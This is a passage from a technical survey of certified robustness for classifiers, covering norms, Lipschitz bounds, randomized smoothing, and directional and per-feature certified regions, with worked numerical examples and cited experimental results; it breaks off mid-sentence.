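# Directional and structure-dependent certified robustness for classifiers

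## Certified regions, norms and randomized smoothing

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list. Certified robustness is the branch of machine learning concerned with proving that small changes to an input won't change the classifier's prediction. Interest in such proofs grew after work published in 2013 and 2014 showed that deliberately chosen changes, often too faint for a person to notice, make otherwise accurate classifiers fail. A proof usually gives each input a single distance, and no change smaller than that distance can alter the prediction. Directional certificates are proofs that give different distances for different directions of change. Structure-dependent certificates use regularities in the data, such as strong correlations between features, to prove more than a single distance allows.

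### Certificates and attacks

Most classifiers compute a score for every class and return the class with the highest score. An image with d values, one per pixel and colour channel, is a point in d-dimensional space. The decision boundary is the set of points where the top two scores tie. A perturbation is a change δ that turns the input x into x + δ. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) defines an adversarial example as a point within a small distance ε of x that the classifier puts in a different class. Its examples are an image of a panda that a network labels a gibbon after invisible noise is added, and a stop sign with stickers that mislead a network but not human drivers.

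The changes that matter are those in the threat model, the set of perturbations that the analyst assumes an adversary or nature can make. A certified region is a set of perturbations that provably leave the prediction at x unchanged. If the region is a ball, its radius is called the certified radius. If the region contains the whole threat model, no perturbation in that model can change the prediction.

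Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, treat a certificate as a yes-or-no rule that is sound but not complete. A "yes" means that the prediction is stable throughout the region, but a "no" can also occur when the input is safe and the method is too weak to prove it. This incompleteness is reasonable to accept because exact verification is NP-complete for networks of ReLU units (which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero), as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) recall in *Lipschitz Thinking*. The running time of every known algorithm grows very rapidly with the size of such networks.

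Practical methods are therefore conservative. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the common principle in terms of margins, the differences between one class's score and those of its rivals. If every margin stays positive over the whole region, the predicted class stays the same. A method may replace the set of outputs the network can produce with a larger set that is easier to handle, provided the larger set contains all of them.

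An attack searches the threat model for an adversarial example, but a failed search does not prove that none exists. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the cycle that followed from treating failed attacks as evidence of robustness. Adversarial training (training on perturbed inputs) stopped single-step attacks, researchers responded with multi-step attacks, defensive distillation countered those, and attackers then broke distillation. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both the share of inputs on which a standard battery of attacks failed and the share that a verifier proved robust. The true robust share lies between the two, so the first can never be lower than the second.

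Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certified region of at least a stated size. Both conditions are needed because a certificate only guarantees that the prediction is stable. Brau and colleagues note that if a model is confidently wrong at x, its certificate only ensures that it stays wrong nearby. Cullen and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier that returns the same class everywhere with probability 0.75, which has a certificate at every point but is useless.

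They also argue that a certificate carries no inherent security, because an input that an attacker has already altered can have one too. This is correct, but a certificate is still useful when the threat model limits how far the attacker can move an input. If a system certifies an input at radius r and the attacker moved it by no more than r, the original lies inside the certified ball, so the system would have made the same prediction without the attack.

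### Measuring a perturbation

A norm assigns a length to a perturbation δ = (δ₁, …, δ_d). Three are in common use:

- the 1-norm, ‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + … + |δ_d|
- the 2-norm, or ordinary Euclidean length, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²)
- the max-norm, ‖δ‖∞, which is the largest of the |δᵢ|

The perturbation (3, −4) has length 7 in the 1-norm, 5 in the 2-norm and 4 in the max-norm. In two dimensions, the perturbations of length at most 1 form a diamond (a cross-polytope in higher dimensions), a disc and a square respectively. A radius therefore means little unless its norm is stated. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), for photographs with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, a 2-norm budget of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel value by its full range of 255 steps, or a thousand pixel values by 8 steps each.

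Every norm has a dual norm, which measures how much a linear score can change when the input is perturbed. If the score is w·x, a sum of the inputs x weighted by w, then a perturbation δ changes it by w·δ. The dual norm ‖w‖\* is the largest value of w·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1, so a perturbation δ changes the score by at most ‖w‖\* × ‖δ‖.

For the same w = (3, −4), a perturbation with 1-norm at most 1 achieves the largest gain by changing only the second feature. That gain is 4, the max-norm of w. If the max-norm is at most 1 instead, both features can change by 1, and the largest gain is 7, the 1-norm of w. If the 2-norm is at most 1, the best direction is that of w itself, and the gain is 5, the 2-norm of w. The 1-norm and max-norm are thus dual to each other, and the 2-norm is its own dual.

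A two-class linear classifier decides by the sign of w·x + b. The distance from x to its decision boundary is exactly |w·x + b| / ‖w‖\*, which is the largest possible certified radius at x.

### The Lipschitz certificate

Neural networks are not linear, but a similar argument works for any classifier whose scores cannot change too fast. A score s is L-Lipschitz if |s(x + δ) − s(x)| ≤ L‖δ‖ for every x and δ. Suppose that holds for every class, and let A be the top class at x and B the runner-up. After a perturbation δ, the score of A is at least s_A(x) − L‖δ‖. No other class has a score above s_B(x) + L‖δ‖. Class A therefore stays on top as long as

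s_A(x) − L‖δ‖ > s_B(x) + L‖δ‖, that is, ‖δ‖ < (s_A(x) − s_B(x)) / (2L).

The factor 2 allows for the worst case, in which the top score falls and the runner-up score rises, both at the maximum rate L. With scores of 0.8 and 0.2 and L = 1, the certified radius is 0.3. *ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) states this certificate for an arbitrary norm. For differentiable scores, L is then the largest dual norm of the gradient over all inputs.

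A slightly different assumption gives a larger radius. If the vector of all scores changes by at most L per unit of distance, measured in the 2-norm, then two scores cannot both change by L over a unit of distance, because their squared changes add up to at most L². The 2 in the formula then becomes √2, and Brau and colleagues use this version.

Once L is known, computing the certificate takes one evaluation of the network. Finding a useful L is harder. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a valid L, but typically one much larger than necessary, which makes the certified radius tiny. Some researchers build networks whose layers all have L = 1 and train them for wide margins. The standard attention layer, the core of today's language models, has no finite L.

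### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids the problem by certifying a different classifier that is smooth by construction. Others had proposed the idea earlier with looser guarantees. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues proved a tight guarantee for Gaussian noise, which remains the standard reference.

Randomized smoothing builds a smoothed classifier g from any base classifier f. It adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the input x. This noise is isotropic, meaning it has the same spread in every direction. If p_c(x) is the probability that f assigns the noisy copy of x to class c, then g returns the class with the highest p_c(x).

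Suppose f returns class A on noisy copies of x with probability at least p, where p is above one half. Moving the input by δ moves the whole cloud of noise by δ. How far can the probability of A fall? An argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics identifies the worst base classifier: it returns A everywhere on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and another class beyond it. Write Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse function. To give A probability p, the flat boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x. After the move it is only σΦ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂ away, and the probability of A is

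Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

This stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p), so R = σΦ⁻¹(p) is a certified radius for g.

The same radius follows from the Lipschitz certificate. Later work showed that Φ⁻¹(p_c(x)), used as the score of class c, changes by at most 1/σ per unit of 2-norm distance for any f. Setting L = 1/σ gives a certified radius of (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). Since the runner-up's probability p_B is at most 1 − p_A, and Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), this radius is at least σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

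The ball is the largest region that can be certified from this information alone. For every perturbation longer than R, some base classifier has the same probability p at x but makes g change its prediction. Certifying a larger or differently shaped region requires different noise or more knowledge about the classifier or the data.

#### The sampling procedure

For a neural network nobody can compute p exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

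1. Run f on a small number of noisy copies of x (100 in their experiments) and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Run f on a much larger, fresh set of n noisy copies (100,000) and count the k copies that fall in the candidate class. Fresh copies matter because a class that won the first count partly by luck would otherwise keep the benefit of that luck.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound p on the candidate's true probability. The usual choice is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, write as the α-quantile of a Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution. Here α is the error rate that the user will accept.
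4. If p is above one half, return the candidate class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, a lower bound of 0.9 requires about 90,300 votes. The same share of votes from only 1,000 copies would reduce the bound to about 0.87 and the radius to roughly 0.56. Sampling also caps the radius, because the bound is only α^(1/n) even if all n copies agree. With n = 100,000, the cap is about 3.8σ, or 1.9. It applies even to a classifier that returns one class everywhere and so has no decision boundary.

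The guarantee is statistical. With α = 0.001, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance, over the random draws of noise, of returning a false certificate for a given input. Some recent methods give a weaker guarantee but run faster. Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the second round of sampling with a single run of the network and bound the rate of false approvals only on average over future inputs. In one ImageNet experiment with this bound set at 5%, their single-run rule certified 56% of images, against 70% for ordinary smoothing with 2,000 runs per image.

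The certificate applies to g, not to f or, strictly, to the program a user runs, which can only estimate g from a finite sample. The prediction routine of Cohen and colleagues abstains when the vote is close, so that it returns a class other than g's with probability at most α. On ImageNet, it abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 noisy copies of each, and on 1% when it used 10,000. An adversary can exploit abstention by pushing an input almost to the edge of its certified ball. The prediction of g does not change there, but the vote may be nearly tied, in which case the routine will often abstain.

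Smoothing also lowers accuracy and makes certification slow. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0, using the best σ for each radius. Ordinary accuracy fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.0. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) treats this as a basic limitation, since no single σ does well at both small and large radii. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on 2019 hardware. The theorem holds for any base classifier f, but Lin and colleagues show that certified accuracy drops sharply if f was trained without noise. The usual remedies are to train f on noisy inputs or, more recently, to remove the noise with a diffusion model before passing the input to f.

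### Covariance and the Mahalanobis norm

Isotropic noise has the same variance in every direction, but real data rarely do. For example, if we plot the brightness of two neighbouring pixels against each other for many images, the points form a long, thin cloud along the rising diagonal, because neighbouring pixels tend to be bright or dark together.

The variance of a feature is its average squared deviation from its mean. The covariance of two features is the average product of their deviations, and it is positive when they rise and fall together. The covariance matrix Σ collects these numbers, with variances on the diagonal and covariances elsewhere. Suppose each pixel has variance 5 and their covariance is 4:

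Σ = [5 4; 4 5], where the semicolon separates the rows.

The principal components of the data are the eigenvectors of Σ, in order of decreasing variance. These are the directions that the matrix stretches without turning, and they are at right angles to one another. Here the first component points along the rising diagonal, with variance 9 (standard deviation 3), and the second points across it, with variance 1 (standard deviation 1). In data with many features, the first few components often account for most of the variance. The genomics article *Multivariate Analysis of Functional Metagenomes* reports that it is not unusual for the first two to account for over 95%.

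The Mahalanobis norm, √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), measures a perturbation δ after dividing its extent along each principal component by the standard deviation there. A step of Euclidean length 3 along the cloud, where the standard deviation is 3, has Mahalanobis length 1, while the same step across the cloud has length 3. The perturbations of Mahalanobis length at most 1 therefore form an ellipse that reaches 3 units along the diagonal and 1 unit across it. Whitening changes coordinates by dividing each principal component by its standard deviation, which turns this ellipse into a circle and the Mahalanobis norm into the 2-norm.

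For isotropic Gaussian noise, the covariance matrix is Σ = σ²I, the Mahalanobis norm of a perturbation δ is √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) = ‖δ‖₂/σ, and the smoothing guarantee holds when this norm is less than Φ⁻¹(p). Whitening extends this guarantee to Gaussian noise with any invertible covariance matrix Σ, and the certified region becomes an ellipsoid.

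## Why one radius for every direction understates robustness

If a classifier's prediction stays the same throughout a ball around an input, the ball's radius can't exceed the distance to the nearest decision boundary, as Eiras and colleagues point out. In most other directions the boundary is usually farther away, and the changes an input meets in use don't all point towards the nearest boundary. A single radius can therefore understate robustness to changes in other directions. The limit on the radius holds by definition, but how much the distance to the boundary varies with direction depends on the classifier, and which changes occur depends on where people use it.

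### Distance along one direction

Let the direction u be a vector of 2-norm 1. The directional distance at x along u is the smallest t > 0 for which the classifier puts x + tu in a different class from x. The distance to the nearest boundary is the smallest directional distance over all u.

Suppose a two-class linear classifier has weights w = (3, 0.3) and gives an input a score of 0.9, with the decision boundary at zero. A step of length t along a unit vector u changes the score by t(w·u). If w·u is negative, the score reaches zero at t = 0.9/|w·u|. Otherwise it never does, and the directional distance is infinite. Moving directly against w lowers the score fastest and reaches the boundary after 0.9/‖w‖₂ ≈ 0.9/3.01 ≈ 0.30. Lowering only the second feature takes a step of 0.9/0.3 = 3.0, about ten times as far.

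The largest safe disc therefore has radius 0.30, although the safe region is an entire half-plane. If the first feature changes by at most 0.1 and the second by less than 2, the score falls by less than 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, so that rectangle is also safe. So is an ellipse that reaches 0.21 along the first axis and 2.1 along the second, which has about five times the area of the disc. Neither shape covers the whole disc, because the disc allows the first feature to change by almost 0.30. An ellipse whose short axis points along w can cover it all, because it can keep the full 0.30 in that direction and extend any distance at right angles to it, where movement leaves the score unchanged.

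Some inputs gain little from allowing a different radius in each direction. Eiras and colleagues compare two inputs of a network trained on a two-dimensional toy problem. The decision boundary curves around one input, and the best ellipse there is nearly a circle. At the other input, the best ellipse is considerably larger than the best disc.

### Random directions in high dimensions

The gap depends on the chosen weights when there are two features, but with thousands of features it is large along almost any random direction. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest boundary of a linear classifier, v the unit vector towards that boundary, and u a random unit vector. A line through x along u meets the boundary at distance r/|v·u|. The squares of u's d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. Since every direction is equally likely, (v·u)², the squared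 component of u along v, also averages 1/d. |v·u| is therefore typically about 1/√d, and the line meets the boundary at a distance of about √d × r.

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has d = 3,072 values, so √d is about 55. The distance to the boundary varies widely around 55r. The median is about 82r, and one line in twenty meets the boundary within 28r. Even a ball with 20 times the radius of the largest safe ball has 99.7% of its volume on the safe side.

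Neural networks have curved boundaries, and the √d factor could fail if the boundary bends towards x. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the factor still holds, up to constants, if the boundary between each relevant pair of classes is flat enough. They also proved a more general result for an adversary who can search for the worst perturbation only within a random m-dimensional subspace. The shortest distance to the boundary within that subspace is about √(d/m) times the shortest distance in the full space.

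Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on networks for MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs). For subspaces between d/4 and d/100 dimensions, the average measured distance was never more than 10% from the prediction. These subspaces are all much larger than a single direction. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, filled much of that gap by adding random noise to 200 ImageNet photographs. They found that √d times the nearest distance, multiplied by a constant they had fitted on a digit classifier, accurately predicted how much noise the network VGG-19 could tolerate. When they cut the colour resolution to 3 bits, which visibly distorts an image, the network still gave most photographs the same label.

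Their analysis also covers Gaussian noise with any covariance matrix Σ. If the variances add up to 1, the noise has to grow to about ‖w‖₂/√(wᵀΣw) times the distance to the nearest decision boundary before it often changes the prediction. This factor is √d for isotropic noise, but only 1 if all the noise lies along w. The √d result therefore assumes changes that have no particular relation to the classifier, which may well be false for natural changes.

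### Directions in real data

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, measured how the distance to the decision boundary varies with the features a network uses. They trained a network on artificial data with 100 dimensions, where one direction separated the classes and the other 99 contained only noise. Using DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, they found a median distance of 2.5 along the separating direction and 102 within a random three-dimensional subspace at right angles to it.

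That forty-fold gap arises partly because the attack could try so few directions. When it could combine all 99 noise directions, the median distance fell to 12.4, only five times the distance along the separating direction. These distances come from an attack, so the true ones may be shorter.

For real images, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues grouped the directions by spatial frequency, from low (broad changes in brightness across the image) to high (fine detail). On MNIST and ImageNet, the decision boundary was close along low frequencies and far away along high ones. On CIFAR-10 the distances were fairly even across the spectrum, so a single radius would understate robustness less there, at least with respect to frequency. When they swapped low and high frequencies in the training images, the pattern on MNIST and ImageNet swapped too, so it comes largely from the data and not just from the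 network's design. The differences disappeared in a randomly chosen set of directions, because each random direction contains a little of the features that the network relies on.

This evidence confirms that the distance to the decision boundary can vary greatly with direction, but the directions in which the boundary is farthest may not be the most useful. Photographs vary mostly at low frequencies, and on ImageNet the boundary is closest in those directions. A classifier may therefore not be robust across a region that extends farthest where the data vary most.

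### Three sources of conservatism

The shape of the ball is one of the reasons a certificate can be smaller than necessary. It is the only reason in the linear example, where the radius of 0.30 is exact and no proof could certify a larger disc.

The proof method can also understate robustness. In *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022) studied certificates that use only the probability p of class A under the smoothing noise, as the standard Gaussian certificate does. They compared two lower bounds on this probability after the input moves a distance ε in the worst direction: the perfect bound, which uses complete knowledge of the base classifier, and the single-noise bound, which assumes the least favourable classifier with the same p.

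Their noise is uniform over a ball of radius r, and their base classifier returns A everywhere except inside a cone with its tip at x. If the cone is so wide that its surface is almost flat, the two bounds agree. The gap between them grows as the cone narrows. For a cone of vanishing width, the gap approaches its maximum of 1 as the number of dimensions grows.

The cause is that high-dimensional balls overlap little even when their centers are close. Moving x moves the ball of noise, and the single-noise bound assumes the classifier never returns A in the part of the new ball outside the old one. For d = 3,072 and a move of one tenth of r, the overlap is about 0.6% of the volume. The bound is then about 0.006 even for a classifier that returns A everywhere, whose output no attack can change. The effect is extreme for uniform noise because it ends abruptly at distance r. Gaussian noise has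 no such edge, so its certified radius would be unlimited if p were known to be exactly 1.

Ettedgui and colleagues tested whether trained networks have such boundaries by slightly increasing the noise radius for three CIFAR-10 networks trained with uniform noise. Wherever the single-noise bound is the best possible, p must fall as the radius grows, but it rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images. The bound is therefore loose at those images, though the test doesn't measure how loose.

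Ettedgui and colleagues suggest probing the base classifier with several noise distributions while still smoothing with only one, so accuracy does not change. With enough distributions, the bound comes arbitrarily close to the perfect bound. However, the number their general proof needs grows exponentially with the dimension, and the remaining optimisation problem is hard. Even the perfect bound certifies a ball, so it would remove the looseness but still give the same radius in every direction.

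Finally, the threat model may contain perturbations that never occur. In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) argue against isotropic smoothing because real data vary mainly along a few directions, so a guarantee for every direction largely covers changes that nobody will see. They would rather certify changes such as a slightly larger or smaller lesion in an X-ray. Enlarging the certified ball to the largest safe radius would not solve this problem.

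### Three remedies

A larger certified region can come from three quite different changes:

- Certify more of the same classifier's safe region, with a better proof or a better-fitting shape. The rectangle and the ellipses in the linear example do this, and the classifier's predictions stay the same.
- Change the classifier. Reducing the first weight from 3 to 1, with the score still at 0.9, moves the nearest boundary from 0.30 to 0.86. Other inputs may now get different predictions, so accuracy has to be measured again. Smoothing the same network with differently shaped noise also belongs here, because it produces a different smoothed classifier.
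- Change the threat model. If a sensor can't misread the first feature by more than 0.1, the rectangle covers errors of almost 2 in the second. Neither the classifier nor its safe region has changed, but someone now has to show that the sensor really has this limit.

Published comparisons can conflate a change in the classifier with robustness that the original certificate missed. If a method reports a larger certified region after changing the noise, the increase may come from a classifier with wider margins, so it doesn't prove that the original classifier was robust beyond its certified radius.

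The choice of threat model also affects training. In *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) compared adversarial training with certified training, which minimises a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. In one experiment, they drew k random orthogonal directions and allowed perturbations of length up to ε along any one of them. As k grows, the best-aligned direction points more directly at the nearest decision boundary, while ε stays the same. The worst perturbation is easy to find by searching along the k lines.

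On points from two concentric spheres in ten dimensions, certified training did increasingly worse than adversarial training as k grew. The gap reached 25 percentage points in ordinary error and 45 points in error under perturbation. On CIFAR-10, the gaps at the largest k were up to 15 points in ordinary error and 5 points in error under perturbation. De Bartolomeis and colleagues attribute the gaps to ReLU units that some allowed perturbations switch on and others switch off, because the approximations in certified training are loosest for these units.

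Two threat models with the same maximum perturbation length can differ greatly in how hard they are to defend against. The experiment doesn't compare the shapes of certificates. It also doesn't isolate the effect of direction, because each larger set of perturbations contains the smaller ones, so it is at least as hard to defend against regardless of direction.

### Natural variation

When perturbations come from measurement error or sensor noise, no adversary is choosing the shortest path across the decision boundary. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, argue that robustness should then be measured by the probability that a realistic random perturbation leaves the prediction unchanged. This probability can differ between two inputs that are equally far from the nearest boundary.

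A single radius understates robustness partly because it ignores the shape of the boundary. Scher and Trügler analyse a rule that returns class 1 only if two features both exceed their thresholds, which gives the boundary a corner. If each feature has an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation 1, an input 1 unit above one threshold and far above the other keeps its class with probability 0.84. An input 1 unit above both thresholds keeps its class with probability 0.84² ≈ 0.71, even though its shortest distance to the boundary is also 1.

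The direction of the errors matters too, even for a linear classifier. In the example with weights (3, 0.3), let the errors have standard deviation 0.1 in the first feature and 1 in the second. The score of 0.9 then has a standard deviation of about 0.42, and the prediction changes with probability 1.7%. Swapping the two standard deviations raises the probability to 38%, although the nearest boundary is still 0.30 away.

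Scher and Trügler compared their measure with the distance to the nearest adversarial example on two small public datasets, Iris and Ionosphere. The two measures ranked the inputs somewhat differently, and how well they agreed depended on the assumed size of the errors. Scher and Trügler also ran a more realistic test on a classifier that predicts poor visibility at Graz airport in Austria from ten weather variables. The weather data include ten alternative estimates for every hour, which they used to calculate a separate error covariance for each input. Many predictions were almost certain to stay the same despite the errors, and none was more likely than not to change, which a forecaster couldn't learn from the shortest distance alone.

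They consider the method suitable only for inputs with few features, because random samples can't cover a high-dimensional space. That seems too pessimistic, since the sampling error in estimating a single probability doesn't grow with the dimension. It is harder to describe realistic errors for thousands of features. The method also doesn't guarantee anything about a particular perturbation. A directional certificate can combine guarantees for particular perturbations with a probability over random ones. If a random perturbation falls inside the certified region with probability 0.99, the prediction stays the same with at least that probability.

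### The worst-case adversary

The main objection is that an adversary doesn't choose directions at random. An adversary limited only by a 2-norm budget can move in any direction, so its best choice is to move toward the nearest decision boundary. The classifier withstands this adversary exactly when the budget is smaller than the distance to that boundary. The radius of the largest safe ball is therefore the right measure of robustness to this adversary and doesn't understate it.

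In the linear example, an adversary with a budget of 0.31 can move the input against w and change the prediction. It doesn't help that the boundary is 3.0 away along the second axis. Nor does it help that 99.7% of a much larger ball is safe, because the adversary will pick a point in the remaining 0.3%. A certificate with a larger volume but a shorter reach in the worst direction is worse against this adversary. Eiras et al. and Niazi et al. both accept that ordinary balls suit worst-case threats.

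An adversary can succeed without access to every direction. By the √(d/m) formula, an adversary confined to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only 10 times as long as the shortest unrestricted one, which may still be too faint to notice. Fawzi and colleagues also tried a non-random subspace, made up of mixtures of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various sizes and positions. It had about 1/228 as many dimensions as the image, but they still found an imperceptible mixture that made a network label the image a pineapple.

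Many threats have limits other than a bound on the 2-norm. A faulty sensor has a known error range for each quantity it measures, and an attacker may control some features but not others. Here, certifying a ball requires protection against changes that can't happen and may leave out larger changes that can. A directional region that contains the whole ball, as the tilted ellipse does, protects just as well against the 2-norm adversary and also covers changes outside the ball.

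This reply is only as good as the evidence for the limits. An attacker who can edit pixel values directly is not bound by how photographs naturally vary, and may prefer directions in which they hardly vary. For natural errors, the assumed distribution can be wrong. When Scher and Trügler replaced uncorrelated errors with randomly correlated ones of the same total variance, the estimated robustness changed noticeably on Iris but very little on Ionosphere. If natural changes point towards the nearest boundary, as the ImageNet measurements suggest they might, even a correct description of them improves little on the ball.

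## Deterministic certificates with a separate bound for each direction

Some certificates are computed directly from a classifier's weights, without random noise. Unlike those from randomized smoothing, they hold with certainty and apply to the network itself, but they need either a conservative approximation of the network or a special kind of network. Researchers have fitted boxes with a different width for each feature for general networks, and have certified all mixtures of a finite list of directions for linear classifiers. If the score is a convex function, a single gradient certifies a half-space.

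### A different width for each feature

In *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019) replace the single max-norm radius with a box. The box around x contains every x + δ with |δᵢ| ≤ εᵢ, so each feature i has its own bound εᵢ in both directions. They look for the box with the largest volume in which the prediction provably stays the same. To find it, they maximise log ε₁ + … + log ε_d, which has the same solution as maximising the volume and is numerically more stable.

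For example, if a linear classifier has weights (3, 0.3) and score 0.9, the score falls by at most 3ε₁ + 0.3ε₂ over the box, and this sum must stay below 0.9. The product ε₁ε₂ is largest when the two terms are equal, which gives widths of just under 0.15 and 1.5. If both widths had to be equal, they would be just under 0.27. The best box has about three times the area of the best square, but it allows only a little over half as much change in the first feature.

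With d features and a score of m, the same reasoning gives εᵢ = m/(d|wᵢ|). The score changes only the size of the box, whose shape depends on the weights and is therefore the same for every input of a linear classifier.

#### Bounding the network's outputs

A neural network has no such formula, so Liu and colleagues bound the range of every unit, layer by layer. A unit in the first layer computes w·x + b. Over the box, its value changes by at most |w₁|ε₁ + … + |w_d|ε_d in either direction, which gives a lower bound l and an upper bound u. There are two ways to extend these bounds to later layers.

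Interval propagation applies the ReLU to l and u and passes the resulting interval to the next layer. This handles the ReLU exactly but loses the dependence between units in the same layer, which share the same inputs. Linear propagation preserves this dependence by approximating the ReLU with linear bounds. If l is negative and u is positive, the ReLU's output for an input z between l and u lies between the parallel lines kz and k(z − l), where k = u/(u − l). Each layer's output is then a linear function of the original input plus an error of known maximum size.

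Liu and colleagues use two small networks to show that neither interval propagation nor linear propagation is always better. Each network has two inputs that start at the same value and can each move by up to ε. The first network has one hidden unit and outputs b·ReLU(a(x₁ − x₂)), with a and b positive. Interval propagation finds the exact output range, from 0 to 2abε, while linear propagation gives a lower bound of −abε. The second network adds a hidden unit that computes ReLU(a(x₂ − x₁)). The two units can never be positive together, but interval propagation bounds them separately and gives an upper bound of 4abε. Linear propagation finds the correct maximum of 2abε.

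Liu and colleagues therefore compute both sets of bounds at every layer and keep the tighter ones. For N layers of n units, interval propagation takes on the order of Nn² operations and linear propagation N²n³.

#### Finding the widths

The prediction is safe if the lower bound on the top class's score exceeds the upper bound on every other class's score. This test is conservative even when the bounds are exact, because the top class's score and another class's score may reach their worst values at different points in the box.

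All the bounds are differentiable functions of the widths (except at isolated kinks), so gradient descent can adjust thousands of widths at once. Liu and colleagues use the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a penalty for violating the safety test and adjusts it during the optimisation. They then shrink all the widths by 1% at a time until the box passes the test, which makes the result a certificate. If the optimiser finds a poor solution, the box will be smaller than it could have been, but still safe.

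#### Volumes and shapes

The table compares boxes of equal widths with boxes of separate widths, for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The adversarial training used a multi-step attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.1. Pixel values run from −1 to 1. The figures are averages over test images, and the "separate widths" column uses the geometric mean of a box's widths, which is the width of a cube with the same volume.

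| Dataset and training | Accuracy | Equal widths | Separate widths | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.2% | 0.0295 | 0.0349 | 1.18 |
| MNIST, adversarial | 98.1% | 0.0692 | 0.1678 | 2.43 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 90.4% | 0.0134 | 0.0141 | 1.05 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 88.4% | 0.0208 | 0.0306 | 1.47 |
| SVHN, ordinary | 84.3% | 0.0022 | 0.0072 | 3.27 |
| SVHN, adversarial | 78.2% | 0.0054 | 0.0281 | 5.20 |

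Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. The MNIST rows are for a network with three hidden layers of 100 units each, and larger networks gave similar ratios.

Each row uses the same network and bounding method, so the ratio measures the effect of shape alone. The average width increases by 5% to 18% for the ordinary MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks, and adversarial training makes this gain considerably larger. For a linear classifier, the ratio equals the arithmetic mean of the |wᵢ| divided by their geometric mean, so it is large when the classifier is very sensitive to some features and barely sensitive to others. This fits the explanation of Liu and colleagues, who think robust networks rely on fewer features. On one MNIST image, a robust network had widths of about 0.4 for some pixels, four times the largest pixel change used in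 training.

Comparisons between rows involve different classifiers, because adversarial training changes the classifier. On MNIST, it multiplies the equal widths by 2.3 and the separate widths by 4.8. Only the factor of 2.3 matters against an adversary who can change every pixel by the same amount.

The boxes have similar shapes from one image to the next. Liu and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two boxes with the same proportions. For an MNIST network with 300 units per layer, the average over all pairs of test images was 0.977 with ordinary training and 0.996 with adversarial training. The least similar pairs scored 0.50 and 0.91, respectively. Boxes with random widths between 0 and 1 would average about 0.75.

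High values are less surprising for the ordinary network, because its boxes may be close to cubes and any two cubes score 1. They are more informative for the robust network, whose box widths vary a lot. Fashion-MNIST is a partial exception, because adversarial training raised the minimum but slightly lowered the average, from 0.981 to 0.975. If shapes are this similar, the shape from one image is a good starting point for the next, but each new box still has to pass the safety test.

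The widths can also show which parts of the image a network uses. For a robust network that separates the digits 1 and 7, the narrowest widths were near the top of the image, where a 7 has a horizontal stroke and a 1 does not. The ordinary network's widths showed hardly any pattern.

A box can only stretch along the feature axes. For a linear classifier with weights (1, 1), raising one feature and lowering the other by the same amount never changes the score, so the safe region is unlimited along that diagonal. The largest box is still a square, so allowing a different width for each feature does not enlarge it. Liu and colleagues suggest rotated boxes but leave them to future work.

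### Sets built from feature scales and correlations

Liu and colleagues let the classifier determine the shape. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues, 2021) instead takes the shape from the data before certification, which changes the threat model. It does this for tabular data, where a ball often makes little sense. In data on loan applicants, for example, credit amount and loan length have a correlation of 0.62, and a realistic false application would be consistent with that.

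Their threat model contains every δ with ‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε, where the matrix Ω encodes what they know about the features. They try several versions:

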